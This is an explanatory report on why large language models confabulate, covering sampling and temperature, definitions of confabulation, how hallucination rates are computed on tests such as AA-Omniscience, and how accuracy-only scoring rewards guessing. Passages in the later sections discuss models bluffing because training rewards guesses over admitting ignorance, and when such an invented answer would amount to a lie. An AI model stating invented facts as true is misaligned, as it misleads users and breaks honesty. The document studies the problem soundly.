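# Confabulation in Large Language Models: Why Error Rates Vary by Question, Wording and Date

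## How a chat model produces an answer

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chat models such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude let users converse with such a program. They sometimes state false things as fluently as true ones. Researchers use the word hallucination for a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. Some prefer the word confabulation when the model has invented an answer without an adequate basis, though definitions differ.

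OpenAI's article *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports that the company's researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the birthday of their colleague Adam Tauman Kalai and the title of his PhD dissertation. It gave three different answers to each question, all wrong. The paper behind the article, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), describes a test in which DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was asked to give the day and month of Kalai's birthday only if it knew. On three attempts it returned 03-07, 15-06 and 01-01, although his birthday is in autumn.

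For the dissertation, the paper prints one answer each from OpenAI's GPT-4o, DeepSeek's R1 and Meta's Llama 4 Scout. The models gave different titles and dated the work to 2002, 2005 and 2007, while the true year is 2001. The birthday answers are odder because they differ even though they all came from one model answering the same question.

### From scores to words

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It has a fixed list of tokens, typically tens or hundreds of thousands of them. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI systems vary, describes how each token is produced. The model uses all the text so far to compute a score for every token on the list. A formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. A separate routine, the decoder, then picks a token and adds it to the text, and the model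 repeats the calculation with the longer text.

Sampling means picking at random in proportion to the probabilities. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of the unfinished sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned", which could continue with "right", "around" or "back". Suppose, with invented numbers, that these words have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. The computer draws a number between 0 and 1. A draw below 0.60 selects "right", one from 0.60 up to 0.90 selects "around", and anything higher selects "back", so people who type the same sentence can see different endings. All three endings make good English, but if the options were different dates for one person's birthday, at most one could be correct.

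A setting called temperature controls how adventurous the draw is. If z is a token's score and T the temperature, then

probability of a token = exp(z/T) ÷ the sum of exp(z/T) over all tokens

A low temperature widens the gaps between the options and a high one narrows them. Scores of 2.0, 1.3 and 0.2 for the three words give roughly the 60, 30 and 10% above when T is 1, and the same scores give quite different odds at other settings (the figures are rounded):

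| Temperature | "right" | "around" | "back" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 78% | 19% | 2% |
| 1.0 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 2.0 | 47% | 33% | 19% |

At temperature zero the formula would divide by zero, so most software treats this as a special case and always takes the top-scoring token. In principle this removes the variation, but it does not correct errors. If the top-scoring birthday is wrong, the user gets the same wrong birthday on every attempt, and may well find it more convincing because it is repeated.

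Many users of recent models cannot change the temperature. A developer who tried to set it to 0.1 on one of OpenAI's GPT-5 models got an error because the model accepted only the default value of 1, and posted the message in *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on the company's forum. The *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, lists temperature among the settings that this Claude model ignores.

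The draws only appear random, because a computer produces them with a fixed procedure that starts from a number called the seed. The same seed always yields the same series of draws, so two copies of a model with the same text, settings and seed will write the same answer if the underlying arithmetic is also identical. Companies that run models for others promise less than identical answers. OpenAI offers developers a seed setting for "mostly deterministic" outputs, and Cohere, another model maker, warns that updates to a model may invalidate a seed.

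Because each token becomes part of the input for the next, one different draw can change everything after it. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a list of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 different 20-token passages. Many current models also write out long reasoning before they answer, sometimes hidden from the user. They generate this reasoning token by token too, so two runs can diverge well before the visible answer begins.

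### What the model has learned, and until when

The scores come from the model's weights, a very large set of numbers that developers adjust during training. In the first stage, pretraining, the model predicts the next word across an enormous amount of text, and each prediction slightly changes the weights. OpenAI describes this stage as involving trillions of words and months on a supercomputer. The second stage, post-training, turns the text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and behaves as its developers want. Kalai and colleagues argue that both stages, as developers now run them, make models more likely to guess.

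A model's "knowledge" is whatever these adjustments left in the weights. According to OpenAI, the weights hold no copies of the training documents. A database with no entry for Kalai's birthday returns an empty result, but a language model has none to return, because it computes a probability for every token whatever the question. After a request for a date in a given format, tokens that form dates will tend to get high probabilities. Kalai and colleagues point out that one could easily build a system that never hallucinates by giving it a fixed list of questions with their answers, adding a calculator, and having it reply "I don't know" to everything else. Most people would have little use for such a system.

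A language model can also abstain, which means replying "I don't know". It produces an abstention in the same way as any other text, so it abstains only when it selects those words over the words of a guess. The prompt in the birthday example practically invited an abstention, but the model gave a date all three times.

A model also has a training cutoff, the date after which it has seen no new text, and this can fall months before the model's public release. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* page lists a cutoff of January 2026 for a model released on 9 June. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives 30 April 2026. Anthropic's *Choosing a model* separates the end of the training data from an earlier date up to which the model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable". For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the training data ended in July 2025 and the earlier date was January 2025. The gap presumably exists because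 people keep writing about events long after they happen, so the training data contains less about the last months before the cutoff.

A model that answers from its weights alone is answering closed-book, like a student in an exam without notes. Many chat products can also search the web. The software fetches pages and adds their text to the input before the model writes its answer. The model still predicts tokens, but its predictions now draw on that text too, so the answer also depends on which pages the search found and whether they are right. The dissertation example is a fair test of closed-book answering because none of the three models searched the web. They might well have found the title with a search, so the example is a poor guide to how a chatbot with search would do.

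### The model and the product around it

Someone who "asks ChatGPT" or "asks Claude" is using a product that contains a model. Several other parts of that product can change an answer even when the model stays the same.

The model itself is the most stable part. Providers offer developers snapshots, which are versions whose weights do not change. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that each of the company's model names now refers to one snapshot, and that an improved version gets a new name. For some older models, the company also accepts a shorter name, called an alias, which points to the most recent snapshot. A developer who used an alias could therefore get a different model from one month to the next without changing their code.

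The snapshot usually runs with a system prompt, a set of instructions that the provider places before the user's first message and that the user does not see in the conversation. Anthropic uses one for Claude Fable 5 in its own apps. Developers with direct access to the same model supply different instructions or none, so the model receives different text from them than from app users, even when both type the same question. Search is also optional. Anthropic's *Models overview* notes that an organization's administrator can disable it, so an employee there could get a closed-book answer to a question that someone elsewhere gets answered from the web.

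Some products also choose between models. Anthropic's safeguards for Claude Fable 5.2 automatically send many flagged questions about cybersecurity and biology to less capable models. An error rate reported for Fable 5.2 in those fields may therefore include answers from other models.

Finally, the hardware and software that run the model can affect its answer. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition slightly affects the result, and that order can depend on how many other requests the server is handling. When two tokens are nearly tied, this tiny difference can determine which one the model picks. In practice, then, even temperature zero doesn't guarantee identical answers. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports 80 different responses from 1,000 runs of the same prompt at that setting. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) cites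 a study in which the choice of software for running the model alone changed test scores by up to 16.6 points.

Anthropic says that it may update the request router, safety classifiers and sampling software around a fixed snapshot, and that this occasionally produces minor differences in behavior. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* guide describes a "system fingerprint", a code attached to responses that changes when the company alters its setup in ways that may affect the output. The code gives developers partial warning of such changes, but someone chatting in an app would not normally see any of this.

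### The parts of a test

To measure how often a model is wrong, researchers need a set of questions, a reference answer for each, a grader to compare the model's answers with the references, and a rule for turning the grader's marks into a score. The grader may be a person, a program that checks for an exact match, or another language model.

A question asking for the day and month of Kalai's birthday would make a typical test item. The reference answer is the true date, and the grader marks "03-07" as wrong and "I don't know" as an abstention. If the model replied "sometime in autumn", the answer would be true but would not match the reference. Evaluators have to decide in advance whether to count such an answer as right, wrong or an abstention, and two careful teams could decide differently.

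Graders make mistakes of their own. Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, four used a language model as grader, and the authors caution that such a grader may occasionally accept a confident wrong answer as correct. The scoring rule can hide a great deal as well. OpenAI compares two of its models on SimpleQA, a test with short factual questions:

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
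|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The older o4-mini scored slightly higher when only right answers were counted, but it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers because it almost never abstained.

A test score also reflects the whole setup in which the model was tested. For the birthday example, Kalai and colleagues name the model, the app they used and the date, 11 May 2025. Readers need at least about this much detail to tell whether a different result next year comes from a better model, a new system prompt or a newly enabled search tool.

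### Predicting a rate and predicting an answer

Four things can vary from one answer to the next: the question, its wording, the run and the date. Kalai and colleagues note that large models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong but do far worse on people who appear in few documents. A user can also word the same question differently, asking when Kalai was born instead of asking for his birthday. The same wording can be run more than once, as it was with DeepSeek-V3. A month later, the same words may reach a new snapshot of the model, or the old snapshot in a changed product.

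A model's error rate can be predictable even when its answers vary. Suppose a model has learned nothing about a person's birthday and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. An observer can forecast with great confidence that it will be wrong about 364 times in 365, but cannot predict which date it will give next.

Real tests mix easy and hard questions, which makes an error rate even less informative about any one answer. If gpt-5-thinking-mini is wrong on 26% of SimpleQA, one would expect about 26 errors in another hundred questions of the same kind. The model could reach that rate by failing on the same quarter of the questions every time, or by failing on every question about one time in four. Asking again returns the same wrong answer in the first case, but in the second it often produces a different one, which gives the user a reason to check.

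## What counts as a confabulation

Doctors described confabulation in patients more than a century before anyone applied the word to computers. In the clinical sense, people confabulate when they produce false memories without intending to deceive, according to *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury*. Bortolotti (2017), in *Stranger than Fiction*, describes Henry, whose memory is poor after damage to the front of his brain. Henry correctly reports that he is married and has four children. Asked how long he has been married, he says four months, though he has been married for 30 years. Asked how he can have four children after four months, he says they are adopted, which is also false. Henry believes both answers, so he isn't lying, and adoption is a reasonable guess for someone who thinks he married four months ago.

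Korsakoff first described confabulation in amnesic patients. *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation* recounts that in 1901 Bonhoeffer separated dream-like, spontaneous confabulations from "confabulations of embarrassment", which appear to fill a gap in memory. A birthday invented by a chatbot looks a lot like the gap-filling kind.

A model's confabulations, like those of these patients, are also hard to catch. *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* (Dalla Barba and La Corte, 2015) reports that less than 5% of confabulations in the studies it reviews were bizarre or fantastic. One patient, MG, told a radiologist that he had brought a friend to the neurology department, where the friend's doctor noticed that MG had problems too and sent him for a scan. The friend did not exist, but the radiologist suspected nothing.

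The same authors give a reason to doubt that confabulation is simply gap-filling. Patients who have completely lost both hippocampi, brain structures needed for memory, have enormous memory gaps but do not confabulate. Patients who do confabulate still have at least some hippocampal tissue, and most of their false memories are real habits or repeated events that they mistake for a single occasion. At least in people, missing knowledge alone is apparently not enough to cause confabulation.

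Clinicians and philosophers also disagree about whether a confabulation has to be false. Older definitions require it, but *Confabulating, Misremembering, Relearning* argues that the same process can produce a true answer by luck. Bortolotti therefore prefers to define confabulation by its lack of grounding in evidence. Bernecker (2017), in *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation*, instead defines it by a missing causal link. A genuine memory depends on the past experience, so a different past would have led to a different memory, but a confabulation does not depend on the past in this way. On either view, a model that correctly guessed Kalai's birthday without any evidence would still have confabulated.

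### From patients to language models

Several writers have argued for "confabulation" over the more popular "hallucination". Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, point out that a hallucination is a sensory experience with no outside cause, whereas a language model makes things up and has no sensory experiences. They concede that "confabulation" is less vivid and less widely understood. Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024), in *Confabulation*, add that the word is kinder to people with mental illness and that healthy people confabulate too. They also observe that researchers often use the two words interchangeably.

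The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) chose the term "confabulation" for its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024), which lists it among twelve risks and defines it as "confidently stated but erroneous or false content" that may mislead users. In a footnote, NIST reports that some commenters objected to "hallucination" and "fabrication" because these words attribute human characteristics to machines. The same objection seems to apply to "confabulation", which also names a symptom of brain damage, and Sui and colleagues call it anthropomorphizing too.

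NIST's broad definition also includes output that departs from the user's input or contradicts the model's earlier output in the same context. A summary that reverses a company's results would count, as would a myth that the model learned from its training data. NIST uses "confabulation" for roughly what most researchers call hallucination, so a reader who moves from the NIST profile to a research paper may find "confabulation" used for far fewer errors.

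The clinical analogy also has limits. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* (2026) locates the similarity in observable behavior, such as filling gaps and keeping a story coherent, rather than in the underlying mechanism. A language model has no memories of its own life to lose. Clinical usage therefore can't settle which model errors count as confabulations, and researchers have had to set their own criteria.

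### Two definitions that nearly reverse each other

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) defines a confabulation as an answer that is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In the paper's example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D, a different mutation of the same protein, even though the instructions are identical. The paper's detector relies on this variation, which is a good reason to define the error by it.

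Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, reserve the word for an error that persists across all equivalent wordings, instructions and sampling settings. If any of these variations brings out the correct answer, they call the error a semantic illusion. They reason that a correct answer shows the model had the knowledge but failed to apply it. When no variation works, the knowledge is probably missing or out of reach. This distinction matters in practice because a better prompt may fix an illusion, but a missing fact has to come from another source.

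Yarin Gal is an author of both papers, which makes the clash more striking. It is easiest to see by asking a question many times and looking at the pattern of answers:

| Pattern over many attempts | Example | Farquhar and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sometimes right, sometimes wrong | The target of sotorasib | Confabulation | Semantic illusion |
| Always wrong, with changing answers | Kalai's birthday, on three attempts | Confabulation | Confabulation |
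| Always wrong, with the same answer | A myth learned in training | Not a confabulation | Confabulation |

The two definitions agree only on the middle row. One counts the sotorasib error as a confabulation but not the learned myth, and the other does the reverse. If a new method is reported to catch most confabulations, readers need to know which paper's definition its developers used.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) makes much the same distinction without using the contested word "confabulation". It calls an error self-consistent if 15 sampled answers all have the same meaning as the model's top-scoring answer, and inconsistent otherwise. The test uses the same wording for every sample, so a self-consistent error could still disappear when someone rephrases the question.

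The term "semantic illusion" comes from psychology. Erickson and Mattson asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* reports that, across four questions of this type, people gave the expected wrong answer 52.3% of the time despite knowing the relevant facts, such as that Noah built the ark. When the experimenters moved the misleading name to the start of a sentence and asked whether the sentence was true, the figure fell to 26.5%. People knew the same facts, but the wording and format changed how well they used them. The comparison with models is imperfect because the Moses question contains a false premise, while Kim and colleagues used ordinary trivia questions.

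Their case for the term "confabulation" is weaker. They argue that in clinical use it refers to errors from missing or inaccessible knowledge, but the hippocampus evidence suggests that missing memories alone do not make patients confabulate, and that many confabulations rearrange real memories.

### How Kim and colleagues label wrong answers

Kim and colleagues first give the model the original question. If the answer is correct, there is no error to classify. Otherwise they look at the answers under a set of test conditions, each a combination of a paraphrase, an instruction and a decoding setting, none of which may add a hint. They count an answer as uncertain if the model declines to reply or openly says that it is unsure. The label depends on what turns up anywhere in the set, including the original attempt:

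| Label | Correct answers | Uncertain answers |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic illusion | At least one | Any number |
| Expressed uncertainty | None | At least one |
| Confabulation | None | None |

Only illusions and confabulations count as hallucinations. Each label describes how one model handles one question, not a single reply. If a model abstains on the original question but answers a paraphrase correctly, the formula classifies the case as a semantic illusion, and therefore a hallucination, even though the model may never have stated anything false. The authors' verbal definition would presumably exclude this case, because it requires an incorrect answer to the original question.

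The experiment tested two fairly small open models, Google's Gemma 3 12B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, on questions from SimpleQA and a similar test, TriviaQA. The researchers used AI to generate 30 paraphrases of each question and checked them for equivalence. They combined the paraphrases with five decoding settings and three instructions to give only an answer.

To find out how many paraphrases a study needs, they drew smaller samples from the full set of 30 and compared the resulting labels with those from the full set. With about ten paraphrases, Cohen's kappa reached roughly 0.8, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The labels also stayed fairly stable when the decoding changed. Llama produced identical text across conditions only 34% of the time, but its labels matched 85% of the time.

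In a second version of the test, the researchers added an instruction that invited the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain. With the set of variants at ten, the wrongly answered questions divided as follows:

| | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-only instructions | 36% | 62% | 2% |
| With the "I don't know" instruction added | 4% | 64% | 32% |

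Adding a single sentence to the instructions thus removed almost nine-tenths of the confabulations. That figure overstates the improvement, because one "I don't know" under any condition is enough to relabel a question as uncertainty, even if the model also gave dozens of confident wrong answers. A user who typed the original question might still get a confident, made-up answer. The percentages also come from a question set assembled for the study, so they are a poor guide to how common each error is in everyday use, let alone in today's largest models.

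Kim and colleagues also audited how other researchers use these terms in 91 papers on text models, all of which had "hallucination" in the title and were published at five major conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 35% defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error. Another 40% counted any factual error, 21% meant output unfaithful to a source, and 4% meant output that contradicts itself. In a survey of 24 first authors, 23 said that hallucination should be kept separate from uncertainty, but only four said they had done so in their own work. Fifteen percent of the papers passed the audit's first two filters and concluded that fixing errors requires outside knowledge. Most of these (11% of all the papers) had not checked whether rewording the question would fix the errors.

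The survey is small, and authors who answer a questionnaire about definitions may care about them more than most authors do. The audit is stronger evidence. Its findings imply that two papers can both report a "hallucination rate" while one counts every wrong answer and the other counts only departures from a document.

### Would a pure guesser pass?

A correct answer under one wording does not prove that the model has the knowledge, because a lucky guess would look the same.

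Suppose a model has narrowed a question down to ten equally likely names and picks one at random each time. It has a 10% chance of being right on each attempt. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 30 is

1 − 0.9^30 ≈ 96%

A model that guesses at random among ten names would almost always count as having both accessible knowledge and a semantic illusion. Even with the recommended ten paraphrases, it would give the right name at least once about 65% of the time.

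The models' success rates are not much higher than the guesser's. Among questions labeled as semantic illusions, Gemma answered a median of 17% of paraphrases correctly and Llama 13%, or about five and four out of 30. The ten-name guesser would average three, and would get at least four right about 35% of the time and at least five about 18% of the time.

Kim and colleagues checked whether their paraphrases gave the answer away. On the whole, the paraphrases barely changed the probability that the model assigned to the correct answer. This is good evidence against accidental hints, but it doesn't rule out lucky guesses. It would help to know how often a guesser would succeed on each question, but the paper doesn't report this.

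The baseline would vary enormously with the number of possible answers. A model guessing a birthday at random from 365 dates would average 0.08 correct answers in 30 attempts, so four correct answers would be overwhelming evidence that it had learned something. If the question were which of five countries won a tournament, random guessing would average six correct answers, so four would be worse than chance. Trivia questions mostly have far more than ten possible answers, so I suspect that many of these illusions do reflect partial knowledge. That is a much weaker claim than that the model has learned the answer, since it may only have narrowed down the options.

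The way the labels settled is also some evidence against pure guessing. If the models were guessing with a 10% chance of success on each attempt, about 35% of cases would count as confabulations and 65% as illusions after ten attempts, close to the study's 36% and 62%. But after 30 attempts, only 4% of all cases would still count as confabulations. In the experiment, the share of confabulations that turned into illusions levelled off at between 18% and 24%. It seems more likely that the models had almost no chance on some questions and a reasonable chance on others.

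Testing a question in more ways gives a model more chances to guess correctly. Thirty paraphrases, three instructions and five decoding settings make 450 combinations. If each gave an independent answer, a model guessing a birthday at random would hit the right date at least once about 71% of the time. The true figure would be lower because low-temperature answers are far from independent. Still, Kim and colleagues treat their confabulation rate as an upper bound on inaccessible knowledge because extra wordings can only turn confabulations into illusions. That works if "accessible" just means that some wording produced the right answer. But the rate can understate missing knowledge, since lucky guesses remove questions from it.

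A stricter test could compare all 30 answers. A correct name that appears five times could be the model's most common answer, if 25 other names appear once each, or it could be outnumbered by one wrong name that appears 25 times. Both cases are semantic illusions with a success rate of 17%, but taking the most common answer would fix only the first.

### Neighboring errors and their hard cases

A confabulation differs from a **learned misconception**, which has a source in the training data, although a bad one. If the training data often repeats the false claim that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, a model that makes the claim is reproducing what it learned. Farquhar and colleagues do not count such errors as confabulations for this reason.

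*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) separates hallucinations with no basis in what the model learned from those that rest on misleading associations. The second kind is harder to classify. For example, a model might give Vienna as a violinist's birthplace because many documents connect her with the city. No document contained the false claim, but the answer draws on real training data and may be stable. Cheang and colleagues found that the model's internal processing in such cases resembles ordinary recall of facts. I would call this a confabulation because a connection with a city is poor grounds for naming a birthplace, but it would look like a misconception to someone who saw only the answers.

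**Outdated facts** were once true. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) tests them separately from gaps in knowledge. A model that names a mayor who left office after its training cutoff is out of date. But if it gives the same name when asked who won an election held after the cutoff, the answer was never true. The model has applied an old fact to an event it has no information about. Kim and colleagues treat information from after the cutoff as absent memory, so on their definition this answer would be a confabulation if it persisted.

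In a **reasoning slip**, the model has the information it needs but uses it incorrectly. Arithmetic is an awkward case for Farquhar and colleagues, who exclude systematic failures of reasoning but include math word problems among their tests. If a model subtracts correctly on most runs but adds on a few, the answers from those few runs are wrong and arbitrary. They are therefore confabulations by the researchers' definition, even though the question supplied every number and the model didn't have to invent anything.

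A **lie** requires an intention to deceive, which clinical confabulation lacks. Farquhar and colleagues therefore set aside cases in which a model "lies" in pursuit of a reward. Kalai and colleagues argue, however, that current training rewards guessing over admitting ignorance, so an invented birthday could also be a product of reward. It would be closer to a lie if the model had the true date, or represented its own ignorance, and stated an invented date as fact because doing so was rewarded. The answer alone cannot establish this, and neither can a correct answer under another wording, which is equally consistent with a lie, a semantic illusion and luck.

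Finally, a model can be **unfaithful to a supplied document**. If a report shows that sales rose and the summary has them falling, the model has contradicted its source, with no gap in its knowledge to fill. If the user asks for a figure that isn't in the report and the model makes one up, that is also a confabulation. True additions are harder to classify. Kim and colleagues' audit includes a 2022 paper by Cao, Dong and Cheung titled *Hallucinated but Factual!* A summary might correctly add the company's founding year, which the model learned in training. A user who wanted only the report's contents could fairly complain, but the model did not invent anything.

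### The terms used from here on

Hallucination remains the umbrella term, and a confabulation is a hallucination in which the model invents an answer without an adequate basis. This definition is closest to Bortolotti's view, and in principle it includes lucky guesses. But graders mark lucky guesses as correct, so error rates leave them out. This hardly matters for questions about birthdays, because blind guesses are rarely right, but on yes-or-no questions half of blind guesses would be correct.

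Testers usually cannot observe whether a model had an adequate basis for its answer, so two further terms describe only what they can see. An arbitrary error is a wrong answer that changes with details that should not matter, such as the random seed or a synonym. A persistent error is a wrong answer that recurs under every wording and setting tested. Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" to mean arbitrary errors. Kim and colleagues include persistent errors, as well as cases where the model gives a different wrong answer to a question each time.

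Neither pattern proves where an error came from. A model with no information about someone's birthday might answer 1 January every time because that date is common in its training data. The error would be persistent even though the date was made up.

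## What a hallucination rate measures

Two people can read the same marked test and report very different hallucination rates, and both can be right, because a rate depends on what they divide the wrong answers by. Suppose a model takes a test of 100 factual questions and a grader marks the results as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Right | Partly right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
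| 56 | 4 | 20 | 20 |

A partly right answer is true but less exact than the question required. Suppose also that each of the model's 80 answers is a short paragraph with five factual claims. Each of the 20 wrong answers contains one false claim. Twelve of the right answers also contain one each, because they gave the requested fact but added a false detail. In total, 32 of the 400 claims are false.

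| What is counted | Divided by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | All questions | 20/100 = 20% |
| Wrong answers | Questions attempted | 20/80 = 25% |
| Wrong answers | Questions not answered fully correctly | 20/44 = 45% |
| Responses with a false claim | All responses | 32/100 = 32% |
| False claims | All claims | 32/400 = 8% |

The first figure, the overall error rate, is useful to someone who wants to know how often a question will produce a wrong answer. The second is more useful to someone who already has an answer, because it excludes the questions on which the model abstained. The third is closer to a measure of bluffing. It is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model didn't answer fully and correctly.

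The last two matter mostly for longer text. In their 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues count a response as an error if it contains at least one falsehood, but they concede that counting the errors would be natural for a request such as a biography. A rate per claim reflects the number of errors, but padding can lower it. If the model added five more true claims to every answer, the rate per claim would halve to 4%, and users would still read the same 32 falsehoods.

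### AA-Omniscience and its formulas

Some of the most widely quoted hallucination figures use the third rate. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a closed-book test run by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Its 6,000 questions cover six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. An AI agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources.

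Under the instructions, the model should answer only if it is confident, and abstaining is better than giving a wrong answer. A second model grades the replies as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For example, the reference answer to a question about the heating value of coal coke is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. A reply of "25" counts as partially correct and "28.0" as incorrect.

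If c, p, i and a are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and abstained answers, then

accuracy = c ÷ (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i ÷ (p + i + a)

index = 100 × (c − i) ÷ (c + p + i + a)

The index runs from −100 to 100, and a model scores 0 if it gives as many wrong answers as right ones. The invented model above would have an accuracy of 56%, a hallucination rate of 45% and an index of 36.

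In September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with the highest accuracy, 67%, and an index of 43. The index is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so the model must have answered 67 − 43 = 24% of all questions wrongly. It failed to give a fully correct answer to 33%, so it gave a wrong answer to about 73% (24/33) of the questions it did not get fully right. (Both published figures are rounded, so the true rate could be from 69% to 77%.) This does not mean that Fable 5.1 makes up 73% of all its answers.

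The lowest hallucination rate on the same board was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a model with only a billion weights from the Chinese lab OpenBMB. Artificial Analysis (2026) had reported in May that this model declines "the vast majority" of the questions and has an index of −1. Allowing for rounding, a rate of 1% means that it got at most 1.5% of the questions wrong, and an index of −1 then means that it got at most 1% right. It therefore abstained, or gave a partially correct answer, on at least 97% of the test. Other models of about this size mostly guess, and have indexes between −70 and −89.

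A user on the model's download page asked whether the result was a mistake, since it put a tiny model ahead of the largest ones. OpenBMB replied that a small model can get such a score by frequently refusing to answer, and that people should read the score alongside the answer rate and accuracy. Jackson and colleagues had already noted that a model that never answered would have an index of 0, which would have ranked fourth among the 36 models they tested. They considered this case rare because every model in their study attempted at least 42% of the questions.

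MiniCPM5-2B, a slightly larger model from the same lab, is a better comparison because it answers enough questions to get some wrong. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), it attempted 29% of the questions, with an accuracy of 8% and an index of −12, so it answered about 20% of all the questions incorrectly.

| | Claude Fable 5.1 | MiniCPM5-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Right, of all questions | 67% | 8% |
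| Wrong, of all questions | 24% | 20% |
| Wrong, of questions attempted | about 25% | about 69% |
| Wrong, of questions not answered fully correctly | about 73% | about 22% |

More than two-thirds of the small model's answers were wrong, while about three-quarters of Fable 5.1's were right, even though the last row makes the small model look more than three times as reliable.

Part of the reason is that the two models' rates cover different questions. Fable 5.1's rate covers only the third of the test that it couldn't answer fully, which presumably contains the hardest questions, while the small model's rate covers nearly the whole test. This also means that a model's rate can rise when it learns more and makes no new mistakes. Suppose the invented model learns the answers to 10 of the questions on which it used to abstain. It now has 66 right answers and the same 20 wrong ones, but its hallucination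 rate rises from 45% to 20/34, or 59%.

### The current scores

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* replaced the original test in October 2026. The company removed questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower and the new figures are not comparable with September's. The index is now called the net score. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 still has the highest accuracy, 68%. The leaders named on the board do not include the newer Claude Fable 5.2 or OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

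The board gives Gemini 4 Carbon a hallucination rate of 11%. If its accuracy is c percent, then

c − 0.11 × (100 − c) = 54

which gives c ≈ 59. Gemini 4 Carbon was therefore right on about 59% of the questions and wrong on about 5%. Fable 5.1 was right on 68% and wrong on 22%. Fable 5.1 gives more right answers but over four times as many wrong ones, and which model is preferable depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

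Gemini 4 Argon now has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. It is not among the top three models by net score, so its net score can't be much above 46, and the same algebra then puts its accuracy below 50%. Its hallucination rate is apparently low partly because it abstains often. Unlike MiniCPM5-1B, it might also know a great deal, but we can't tell from the published rate alone.

### Why accuracy scoring rewards guessing

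Most tests report only accuracy. A right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer or an abstention earns none. If a model's best guess has a probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average, so it never scores lower than abstaining.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026; developed from their 2025 preprint) that scoring models on accuracy helps to explain why hallucinations survive post-training. Developers use test scores to choose their data, methods and final models. If the scores favor guessing, those choices will too, even if no one at the company wants a model that bluffs. They have a separate argument for why pretraining produces hallucinations.

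One analysis of ten influential tests found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which a reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4 points, while a fair reply with factual errors can get 5 or 6, so a hallucination may still score higher than an honest abstention. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) finds that four more of the standard tests give no credit for abstaining, and adds that the incentive to guess is strongest in multiple choice. Random guessing scores 25% on average when questions have four options. On open questions, guessing raises the score only if the model has some information about the answer.

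Kalai and colleagues also tested whether judging models by accuracy would discourage developers from fixing the problem. They took four leading models of the time and added a simple safeguard, in which the model answers each SimpleQA question twice and abstains if its answers are inconsistent. All four models made fewer errors but also lost accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the safeguard. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 71% to 61%, and GPT-5's from 49% to 42%.

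This shows that guessing raises accuracy scores and that a useful safeguard can lower them. It is weaker evidence that test scores are a major cause of hallucination in the models people use, because the researchers did not train models under different scoring rules and compare them. Companies can evidently resist the incentive to raise accuracy scores to some extent, since OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it scores below the older o4-mini on SimpleQA accuracy.

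Kalai and colleagues argue that accuracy will not reach 100%, however capable models become, because some questions are unanswerable. If nobody ever published a person's birthday, for example, neither a larger model nor a web search will find it. The scoring of abstentions will therefore still matter as models improve.

### How large the penalty should be

The classic remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers, as some school exams do. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer costs L points. A guess with probability p of being right earns on average

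p − L × (1 − p)

This is more than zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above some confidence t, set t = L/(1 + L) and solve for L:

L = t/(1 − t)

| Answer only if more confident than | Penalty for a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 75% | 3 |
| 90% | 9 |

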